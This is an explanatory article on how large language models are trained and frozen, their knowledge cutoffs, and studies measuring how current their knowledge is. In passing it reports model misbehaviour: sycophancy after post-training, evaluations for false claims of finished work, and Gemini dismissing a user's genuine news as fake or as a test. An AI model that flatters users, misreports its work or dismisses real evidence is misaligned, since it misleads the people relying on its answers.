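# Knowledge cutoffs, no learning from use, and overconfident errors in large language models

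## How a language model is trained, frozen and used

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. A model makes each prediction using a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer has already adjusted using an enormous collection of documents. The collection contains nothing written after a certain date, and the weights normally don't change while people use the model.

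On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a new model for ChatGPT that scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the same day that some key limitations remained. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes four limitations in the model's knowledge and reliability. GPT-4 generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021, when the vast majority of its pretraining data ended. It did not learn from its experience, and it could be "overly gullible in accepting obviously false statements from a user". It could also be confidently wrong, failing to double-check its work when a mistake was likely. A footnote adds that the training data contained a small amount of newer material, so GPT-4 might answer some questions about 2022 correctly and still know very little about that year.

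*Global-Liar* (2024) tested the factual accuracy of several versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 300 statements from after September 2021 and compared the results with those on earlier statements. Every version was markedly less accurate on the later statements. The June version of GPT-4, the newest in the test, had the largest drop and did worse on the later statements than most of the older models.

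Developers collect text, train a model on it, freeze its weights, test it, and then release it to the public. This order explains why the model lacks information about recent events and doesn't learn from use. Its gullibility and misplaced confidence have more to do with what the training rewards.

### From corpus to finished model

The developer starts by gathering a corpus, the body of text on which the model will train. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, describes a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). It includes Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected, data from partner organisations, examples that people wrote for training, and synthetic text from earlier OpenAI models. Filters remove duplicates, low-quality text and unsafe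 or illegal content.

A corpus like this does not stop at a single date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, but the crawl ran into May and some data date from as late as 6 August, four weeks before the model went on the European market. The GPT-4 footnote described the same problem three years earlier. Some developers publish separate dates for separate stages of training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code-writing models, reports that the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra run to September 2025 and its post-training data to May 2026. The same review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

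Even a clearly stated cutoff date can overstate how current a model's knowledge is. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* guide explained that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on public information through July 2025 but that its knowledge was most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. The *reported cutoff* is the date a developer gives for the end of the training data. The *effective cutoff* is the date that best matches the model's knowledge of a subject, and it can be much earlier.

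Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets out the mathematics. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At every position in every document it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training program looks up the probability it gave to the token that really did come next. The weights, written together as θ, should make this total, the loss, as small as possible:

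L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions in all documents. A position adds 6.9 to the loss if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.001, and 0.69 if it gave it a probability of 0.5. After each batch of text, the program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

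The loss falls when the model predicts the documents well, whether or not what they say is true. OpenAI wrote on its GPT-4 launch page that the model's training corpus included correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, and both self-contradictory and consistent statements.

After pretraining, a model continues text, so it may answer a question or produce something far from what the user wanted. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and its weights are adjusted to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers now also reward results that a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem. Post-training changes how a model responds more than what it knows. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. Post-training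 also has side effects. Krishnamurthy attributes sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with the user, to this stage, and GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less closely afterwards.

When training ends, the weights stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the stages of a current model as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy, and notes that the freeze is easy to miss. Evaluators test this fixed set of weights. Anthropic (2026), for example, ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims of finished work. The developer then loads the weights onto its servers, and everyone who selects that model gets the same ones.

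Whether the weights behind a model name stay the same depends on the product. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never alters the weights behind an existing model ID and gives any updated version a new ID. The software around the model, including the safety filters and the method of picking each token, can still change, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour. In 2023, OpenAI let developers choose between "gpt-4", which moved automatically to newer versions, and "gpt-4-0314", which stayed with the March release. So a user who feels that a model has changed since last week may well be right, even if the model has learned nothing from its users.

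These steps take time, so a model is released months after its cutoff. GPT-4 came out eighteen months after its main training data ended. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the gap was seven months. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) attributes that gap to the expense of retraining and the need to filter the data. The gap for GPT-6 Astra was about four months.

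### One fact in training and in a chat

Suppose that an imaginary town, Port Ellery, elects Ana Ruiz as mayor, and that a thousand documents in the corpus mention her election, including news stories, council minutes and a biography. The thousand is only illustrative, as no fixed number of mentions makes a model learn a fact. Each time training reaches a phrase such as "the mayor of Port Ellery, Ana", the model assigns a probability to "Ruiz". At first the probability is tiny and the loss is high. Each update adjusts the weights slightly, and by the last of the documents "Ruiz" has become the likely continuation in many different phrasings. The fact is spread across weights that also affect many other predictions, so an engineer cannot look it up and correct it as a single entry. Once the developer freezes the weights, the model can name Ruiz in any conversation for as long as it remains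 in service.

Ruiz resigns after the cutoff. A user tells the model that Tom Okafor is now mayor of Port Ellery, then asks for a letter to the mayor. The user's sentence enters the context window, which is the text the model can read at one time, including the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any attached documents. To write the letter, the model computes the probability of each next token from its fixed weights and the tokens in the window. With Okafor's name in the window, the model is likely to address the letter to him. Researchers call this in-context learning, a name that can mislead because the weights do not change. In Krishnamurthy's equation for this stage, the trained parameters are constants and only the tokens vary. If the user asks for the letter again in a new conversation, the window no longer contains the sentence about Okafor, and the model addresses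 the letter to Ruiz.

If the user had made Okafor up, his name would have entered the window in the same way, because the computation has no separate input that marks a statement as true. Whether the model objects depends on the habits that training has left in the weights, including any habit of agreeing. A question about the mayor with no other context may also get different answers on different tries, since the software normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities. This variation can also look like learning or forgetting.

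Context windows have grown from 8,192 tokens in the standard GPT-4 of March 2023, about a dozen pages by OpenAI's rule of thumb, to 1,050,000 in GPT-6 Astra, about 1,600 pages. A user can now give a model an entire archive of recent news about Port Ellery, but the archive will be gone from the next conversation, just as the single sentence was.

A chat can affect a model's weights only slowly, through the training of a later model. OpenAI may use conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex for this training, depending on users' settings and opt-outs, and its summary for GPT-6 Astra lists them among the sources. The sentence about Okafor might pass the filters and become one line among trillions of tokens in a future corpus, but that would not change the model the user was talking to.

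### Four things that people call updating

When someone says an assistant "has been updated", any of four things may have happened. The table illustrates each, using the new mayor as an example.

| Event | What happens to the weights | How Okafor's name gets into an answer |
|---|---|---|
| New model release | The developer replaces the whole set | The new model's corpus includes reports of his election |
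| Further training | The developer adjusts the existing set | Training on recent documents makes his name more probable |
| Retrieval | Nothing | Software finds an article and places it in the context window |
| Saved notes | Nothing | Software places a note from an earlier chat in the context window |

A new release can move a model's knowledge forward by months at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a release date of 9 June 2026 and a January cutoff. Its successor came out on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a June cutoff. A user who switched that day got a model with about five more months of world events in its knowledge. But a higher version number doesn't guarantee a later cutoff, since Anthropic lists the same June cutoff for Fable 5.2.

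Further training starts from existing weights, which takes far fewer resources than starting over, as the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) stresses. Its typical risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which new material overwrites older knowledge or abilities. The methods for avoiding this need their own section. Users seldom see this kind of training directly, because the result usually reaches them as a new release or an unannounced version change. For example, some people found that GPT-4 in ChatGPT seemed to know about events up to September 2023. The Decoder's *ChatGPT might have been updated with more recent information* relayed these reports with a warning that ChatGPT had invented end dates for its training data before, which makes asking a model an unreliable way to learn when its knowledge stops.

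Retrieval means fetching outside text, for instance by web search, and placing it in the context window before the model answers. It is the usual remedy for an old cutoff, but it is optional. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes web search as a tool that a model may support and that an organisation's administrator can disable. The same model may therefore name Okafor in one application and Ruiz in another.

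OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory, a set of saved notes, in April 2024. When a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July, the system wrote a note and made it available in later chats. OpenAI has since compared this to talking with someone who took a few notes but forgot everything else, and it concedes that the notes tended to become outdated. From April 2025, ChatGPT could also use information from past chats that was not in the notes. The model seems to the user to be getting to know them, but its weights are the same for every user. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete the memory drawn from it, so a user who wants something forgotten has to remove the memory itself.

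### Why developers keep the weights fixed

A model that adjusted its weights after every conversation would not need a cutoff in the present sense, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects strong demand for one. A frozen coding assistant trained in January does not know the software libraries released in March, and it repeats a mistake that its user has corrected a hundred times. One obstacle is cost. Continuous training of a large model takes heavy computing resources, which *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) sees as a particular problem for smaller organisations. Testing may be a bigger obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in service is the loss of certification, because a released model's benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. Later learning could also undo the training that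 makes a model refuse dangerous requests, since its effects are stored in the same weights. Privacy is a further obstacle. If one customer's medical history changed the shared weights, it might surface in another customer's answer, and while an operator can delete a stored document or note, nobody can reliably remove a single item from the weights. Giving each customer a private set of weights would avoid the leak but would be very expensive. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available are roughly proportional to the number of models served, and a separate model for every user would mean serving millions.

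## Measuring what open models know of each year: the Dated Data study

Most people who use a model can judge the age of its knowledge only by the cutoff date that the developer reports. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested whether a single date can describe everything a model has learned. They introduced the term *effective cutoff* and applied it separately to each source or topic in the training data. In their example, a person asks a model for tax advice without realising that its knowledge of the tax code stops at 2022, although the developer has advertised a 2023 cutoff.

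Cheng and colleagues looked for such gaps by measuring how well each model predicted texts of known date. Asking the model questions could also reveal gaps, but a wrong answer can have many causes.

### Perplexity

Their measure, perplexity, follows directly from the training loss. Take the loss at every token in a text, average it, and raise e to the power of that average:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ))

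N is the number of predicted tokens. Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every actual next token a probability of 1, and rises as the text becomes harder for the model to predict.

Suppose an encyclopedia article on Port Ellery contains a three-token phrase ending in "Ruiz", and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, the same as if the model had faced four equally likely tokens each time. After Ruiz resigns, an editor changes the name to "Okafor", and the model gives this token a probability of only 0.001. The product drops to 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20. The model predicts the older version better, which suggests that it learned mostly from text written before the resignation.

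A single article is weak evidence of what a model knows. If a Wikipedia page turns into a redirect for a month, for example, its perplexity will jump for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. The researchers therefore needed thousands of texts for every month.

### Seven years of Wikipedia and four of the *New York Times*

For the first collection, the team took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles, left out about 100 that did not yet exist in 2016, and downloaded a version of each remaining article for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. The topics stay the same and only the wording changes. If a model learned mainly from one period's Wikipedia, its perplexity should be lowest on the versions from that period.

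The second collection has 500 unrelated *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. It ends there because Common Crawl later removed the newspaper's articles over copyright concerns. News articles seldom change after publication, so a cutoff shows up here as a rise in perplexity once the articles are too recent for the model to have trained on them.

For each month, the researchers averaged the middle 95% of scores. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, because models divide text into tokens differently and their raw perplexities are not comparable. The rescaled curve shows which month fits a model best, but not how much better it fits than the neighbouring months.

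The method needs a model that gives the probability of any text a researcher supplies, and checking the result requires the training data. The team therefore concentrated on models with public or at least well-described corpora, including OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team also analysed some closed models but could not verify those findings in the same way.

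### Where the dates matched and where they did not

For every model that the team could test on the newspaper articles, perplexity rose as expected in early 2020, when the web pages in the model's training data ended.

On Wikipedia, the results for the Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J model families were also as expected. All three were trained on the Pile, a public corpus that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their perplexity dropped noticeably on article versions from around that month. In newer models, the dates did not match as well. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, yet it best fitted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. Taking the date of that copy as the model's cutoff would therefore give a date nearly four years too late.

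FalconRW was trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus that draws on web crawls up to February 2023 and excludes every page from Wikipedia's own site. The model still fitted Wikipedia, and it fitted article versions from around January 2020 best, because other websites had copied them.

Model size made little difference to these dates. Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 billion to 65 billion. The smaller models had more uneven curves, but within each family the lowest point came at the same date.

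### Old pages in new crawls

To find out why the dates differed, the researchers built a searchable index of nearly four trillion tokens of training data. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten closest matches in a corpus. They counted a match as a copy if changing less than a fifth of its text would turn it into one of the article's monthly versions, and they assigned it to the month whose version it most resembled.

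"Dated Data" reports that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents it found in RedPajama were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl. A crawl made in 2023 collects whatever is online at the time, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years earlier and never updated. Adding recent crawls to a corpus therefore also adds a good deal of old text.

Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their filters miss many of these copies. RefinedWeb, for example, contains two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty with passages that are identical except for the footnote numbers. C4, a cleaned-up crawl from April 2019, contains two documents that differ only in their spacing. A filter that searches for exact repetition misses such near-duplicates. Some exact duplicates also remained in RedPajama. The current version of an article, by contrast, typically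 appeared once in the official copy of Wikipedia, and many older versions outweighed it in training.

The Pythia models provide a test of this explanation. The Pile's creators deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Pythia's developers also trained a second set of models on a deduplicated Pile, which lacks the extra copies. In these models, the sharp drop at March 2020 disappeared and the best fit moved to an earlier date, towards the older Wikipedia pages in the web crawl. Deduplication also changes the rest of the corpus, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of Wikipedia, but the shift is consistent with the explanation. The result also means that a routine cleaning step can make a model's knowledge older. A developer who wants a late effective cutoff may have to repeat the newest version of a source or find and delete the old ones.

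The same reasoning explains why models learn little about the last months before a cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years. If Ana Ruiz had won her election a month before the reported cutoff, the corpus might contain the first news stories, but the biography and most of the council minutes would not exist yet. Her name would appear in perhaps a few dozen documents instead of the thousand an earlier election would have left, so the model would have had far fewer chances to learn that she had won.

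Perplexity shows which version of a text a model predicts best, which is only indirect evidence of how it will answer questions. RedPajama's corpus included the 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so the model might well answer some questions about 2022 correctly. Ai2 warns that a model with an old effective cutoff might repeat outdated medical facts as if they were current. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test answers.

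### Dating closed models with questions about the news

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues at the University of Lodz (2025) tested models' answers instead, which allowed them to include closed models. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven for each week. Each question needed an answer that nobody could have known before the news broke. They rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, for example, because the holiday falls on 5 May every year.

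Each model was told to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. DeepSeek-V3 then graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The team ordered the grades by event date and used an algorithm called PELT to find sudden changes in the average. PELT divides the series into stretches within which the grades vary little, with a penalty for each extra division so that it doesn't treat every small fluctuation as a break. The team counted refusals separately, because a model may have learned about an event and still refuse to discuss it if post-training taught it to refuse questions about events after a certain date.

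The table compares the breaks for six models with the dates their developers gave and the dates the models gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
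| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |

All three dates agree for GPT-4o. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024 and then refused most questions, so xAI's stated cutoff is a good guide to where the model's knowledge ends, while the model's own answer is about a year too early. The accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell ten months before its official cutoff. After that drop, it still tried to answer about two thirds of the questions, with an average grade of only 0.19.

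Claude Sonnet 4's average grade fell in two steps, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a more limited selection. But 12 of the 35 models in the study, from nine different companies, have their first break in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all stopped collecting data in the same month. They may have relied on some of the same web sources, or the questions may become harder around that date, though not impossible, since GPT-4o and Grok-4 show no break there. The final break, where accuracy collapses and refusals usually rise, is better evidence of a cutoff than the first.

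The two Gemma models have the same official cutoff but different breaks, whereas model size did not affect the dates in the perplexity study. Answering a question is harder than assigning a high probability to a familiar text, and the smaller model scored only 0.36 for events before its break. For events after the break, it refused in 12.6% of cases, compared with 46.1% for the larger model.

Lucky guesses add some error, since a model guessing which of two tennis players won a match has an even chance of being right. To check the effect, the team examined a model that often attempted questions about events after its cutoff. It received the top grade on 20 of 252 such questions, too few to hide the break in its scores.

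### When the outdated fact is medical advice

Much time-sensitive knowledge has no obvious date, unlike the result of a tennis match. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, indirectly, whether manufacturing workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre needed intervention. The European Union had adopted that level as a limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. Llama relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that its information might be out of date.

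*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* examined this problem with the COVID-19 treatment guidelines that the Infectious Diseases Society of America issued in August 2021 and June 2023. The study automatically generated 363 multiple-choice questions from the recommendations that had changed between the two versions, and tested five models on them. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs were before June 2023, did significantly worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all scored over 90%.

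The study attributes the improvement to more recent training data and argues that developers should treat the age of a model's knowledge as a safety issue. The comparison cannot fully support the first claim, because the three successful models were also newer and generally more capable. Questions about advice that did not change between the two guidelines would have helped separate these effects. *Global-Liar* compared earlier and later statements within each model and found that every version did worse on the later ones, which is stronger evidence that missing data lowers accuracy. The medical study still identifies a real hazard, because a doctor who receives fluent advice from 2021 cannot easily tell that it has been replaced.

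### Cutoffs in late 2026

Recent models had a much shorter lag at release than GPT-4's eighteen months, as the table below shows. If a developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the lag runs from the end of that month.

| Model | Release date (2026) | Reported cutoff | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | January 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | June 2026 | 2 months |
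| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | March 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 30 April 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | June 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | June 2026 | 3–4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | June 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 18 May 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 1 June 2026 | 5½ months |

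The cutoffs for the two GPT-6.2 models come from OpenAI's *Compare models* page, and their release date comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported the September launch. Anthropic lists the June cutoff for its current models, and the research group Epoch AI gave the release date of Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. The date for Gemini 3.8 Flash is the date of its entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

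A newer model's knowledge can be more out of date at release than its predecessor's was. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only 18 days later. The cheaper Sol has slightly more recent knowledge than Astra, so a higher price does not guarantee a later cutoff.

Anthropic calls the two dates it gave for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the *training data cutoff* and the *reliable knowledge cutoff*. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training data cutoff of July 2025, while Anthropic puts the reliable cutoff at February 2025. Someone who relied on the July date would expect good answers about the five months after February, which the model covers only thinly.

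For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. Anthropic may have found ways to collect and emphasise recent text, but its specification gives no measurements. By the time training ended, people had written far less about June 2026 than about June 2025. Independent tests like LLMLagBench could measure how reliable the model's knowledge of June 2026 is.

The lag also grows while a model stays in use. Haiku 4.5 was still in Anthropic's main model comparison at the start of September 2026, eighteen months after its reliable knowledge ended. GPT-4 was about that far behind at launch.

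Google describes a different kind of split, by subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, like that of the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The card for an earlier model in the family, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, also gave March 2026, but its note on the cutoff did not include that warning. With the warning, Google in effect concedes what Cheng and colleagues had found in open models, that one model can have different cutoffs for different subjects. The newer card does not list the domains that stop in January 2025, so a user cannot tell in advance whether an answer will be five or nineteen months out of date.

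## Gemini 3 and the year it would not accept

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, almost ten months after the Gemini 3 family's January 2025 knowledge cutoff. The day before, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, tried the model through early access and told it the year was 2025. The model replied that he must be trying to trick it.

*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes Karpathy's account. He gave the model articles, Wikipedia entries and image-search results from 2025. It replied that they were all fake, citing tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of AI generation. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the Google Search tool. With search on, the model looked up the news and conceded. TechCrunch's report, which BusinessGhana reprinted, quotes part of the reply: "You were right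 about everything. My internal clock was wrong." The model also confirmed headlines he had shown it earlier, including one about the delay of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI.

The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) prints more of the reply, in which the model attributed its mistake to pretraining data that ended in 2024. That explanation is roughly correct, but a language model has no internal clock, and its explanation of a mistake is also generated text, which may not match what happened inside it.

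Karpathy's articles and the search results both entered the context window, and the weights stayed the same. The model dismissed the news when a user supplied it but accepted it when the search tool did, which suggests that the source mattered. One conversation is not enough to establish this, and Karpathy thought that he might have had an earlier version with "a stale system prompt". The system prompt is the developer's instructions at the start of the context window, and it often includes the current date. If it was out of date, the error was partly due to the prompt rather than the model.

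### With the date supplied and search switched on

A missing date does explain some cases. In April 2025 a user of the older Gemini 2.5 started the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025) on Google's developer forum. The user had found a note in the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, that dates in 2025 were far in the future and probably came from a faulty system clock. When the user told the model that it was 3 April 2025, its reasoning listed a typo as the most likely explanation, followed by a test or a wrong clock, and the model replied that by its own clock the date was 3 April 2024. The day and month must have come from the conversation, and only the year from training. Another user in the thread described searching for the cause of an administration problem that the model had wrongly attributed to the computer's date.

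Others replied that the Gemini app can look up the date, but AI Studio, Google's site for developers, does not provide it by default. In June, *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (tanaikech, 2025) confirmed that a program using Gemini has to supply the date.

Alice Blair's experience with Gemini 3 was different because the system prompt contained the correct date. Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the model to edit an issue. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), she quotes reasoning in which the model treated 18 November 2025 as an imagined future, her newsletter as fiction, and OpenAI's GPT-5 as an invented model. The editing suggestions did not show this, so a user who did not open the reasoning would not have known.

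In February 2026 another user published excerpts from Gemini's reasoning with search switched on. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning first described news pages from 2026 as signs of satire or an alternate reality. When asked about the leading language models, its reasoning described GPT-5.2 as speculation, although GPT-5.2 was a real model and appeared in the search results. When asked about the vice president hosting a podcast from the White House, its reasoning described the search results as almost certainly simulated and the question as a test. It cited the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test.

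The user found the answers nearly always reasonable and objected mainly to the wasted effort. Because the user chose the excerpts, we can't tell from them how often this happens, but they do show that search and a correct date don't always prevent it. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a worse result for another user, in Google's coding tool. Gemini offered to add references to a website, and every link it added was dead. When this user asked why, the model replied that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. The Gemini app gave the same user several current, working links.

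### Missing facts and elapsed time

These cases involve two separate problems, missing information about recent events and a wrong assumption about the current date. Suppose Ana Ruiz resigned as mayor of Port Ellery in June 2025 and was replaced by a Mayor Okafor. The training data of a model with a January 2025 cutoff would not include this, but the model could still allow for the possibility. If it comes out ten months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the following year, the average question arrives sixteen months after the cutoff. A model that allowed for this delay would treat an article about Mayor Okafor as ordinary news. Gemini's reasoning instead placed the present near the end of its training data, and so treated a genuine later article as a forgery or a forecast.

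The training text makes this an easy mistake. In a corpus that ends in January 2025, nearly every document that mentions 2026 is a forecast, a schedule or a piece of fiction. A model trained on this corpus learns to continue text about 2026 in the same speculative way. Researchers at Stanford University have measured a version of this effect in the model's choice of verbs.

### The stated year and the year in the grammar

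van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's present in two ways. For the *declarative year*, they asked directly, using ten prompts such as a request for a story that starts with the current year. They averaged the years in the answers and rounded to the nearest whole year.

For the *associative year*, they gave the model the words "In [year] there" and recorded the probabilities of the next word. After "In 1960 there" a model strongly favours "was", and for a year far in the future it favours "will". The associative year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms:

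p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

These five words accounted for over 90% of the probability on average in each of the 13 models in the main comparison. The researchers grouped present and future together because English often uses the same form for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". Other sentences showed a similar shift, including twelve in which the verb comes before the year.

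The 13 models had only been pretrained, and the researchers knew when each one's training data ended. The associative year missed that date by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method that Cheng and colleagues had used on Wikipedia. For RedPajama, whose data ran to June 2023, the verb-tense estimate was 2021, about two years closer than the perplexity estimate. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but it put OLMo2-7B's present in January 2029.

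The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Cheng and colleagues were not using perplexity to estimate where the training data end. Verb tense is better for that, but it is a weaker guide to how current the model's facts are, as another of the Stanford team's experiments shows. They asked two sizes of OLMo2 for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host city of the most recent Winter Olympics. Before post-training, the models gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. After the first step of post-training, they gave the current answer for 25% of prompts and declined to answer 54%.

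### Where the two years come from

OLMo2 is pretrained in two stages, first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. From the first stage to the second, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Because Ai2 publishes its training data, van Adrichem and colleagues could also count how often each verb form followed the exact words "In [year] there". The counts alone gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The model's grammatical present therefore follows its training text quite closely. Post-training left it almost unchanged.

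The declarative year becomes consistent across prompts only during supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations. Before this step, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts. Afterwards, whenever the model answered with a year, it gave 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

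To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. A model trained on examples without any years consistently answered 2021. When they shifted every year in the examples, for instance by 200 years, the model's answer shifted by the same amount. Learning to follow instructions thus makes the answer consistent, while any years in the examples determine which year the model gives.

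The team then looked for both years inside OLMo2-7B. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The researchers ran the model on two prompts with different years, such as 1960 and 2090, and copied part of the activations from one run into the other. They searched for the smallest useful part to copy. Copying a single direction in the activations, in effect one number, was enough to change the tense, and the model continued the 1960 prompt as though it contained the other year. They found this direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22.

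A network with random weights had no such direction. Copying from a prompt without a year, such as "In summary there", did not work, but copying from four-digit numbers that were not dates worked in the early layers, so the direction in those layers seems to respond to anything that looks like a year. The researchers compare the mechanism to factual recall, with the year as the entity and the tense as a fact about it.

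For the declarative year, the team disabled parts of the network, five layers at a time and at one token, and measured the effect on the probability of a year's first three digits. The prediction depended on different tokens and layers for "What is the date today?" than for "Current year:". The first token of a prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. The team found no mechanism common to all the phrasings, but the test disabled only one token at a time, so it could have missed a mechanism spread over several.

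### Three attempts to change the year

A developer updating a model would want both years to move together. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to achieve this in versions of OLMo2-1B using a dated prompt, fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights. The table gives the results for three of their target years, with the declarative year listed before the associative year.

| Method | Target 2005 | Target 2041 | Target 2223 |
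|---|---|---|---|
| Year stated in the prompt | 2005, 2020 | 2041, 2024 | 2223, 2023 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2005, 2020 | 2041, 2040 | 2223, 2022 |
| Weight edit for the declarative year | 2005, 2023 | 2041, 2020 | 2223, 2020 |
| Weight edit for the associative year | 2023, 1999 | 2023, 2041 | 2022, 2223 |

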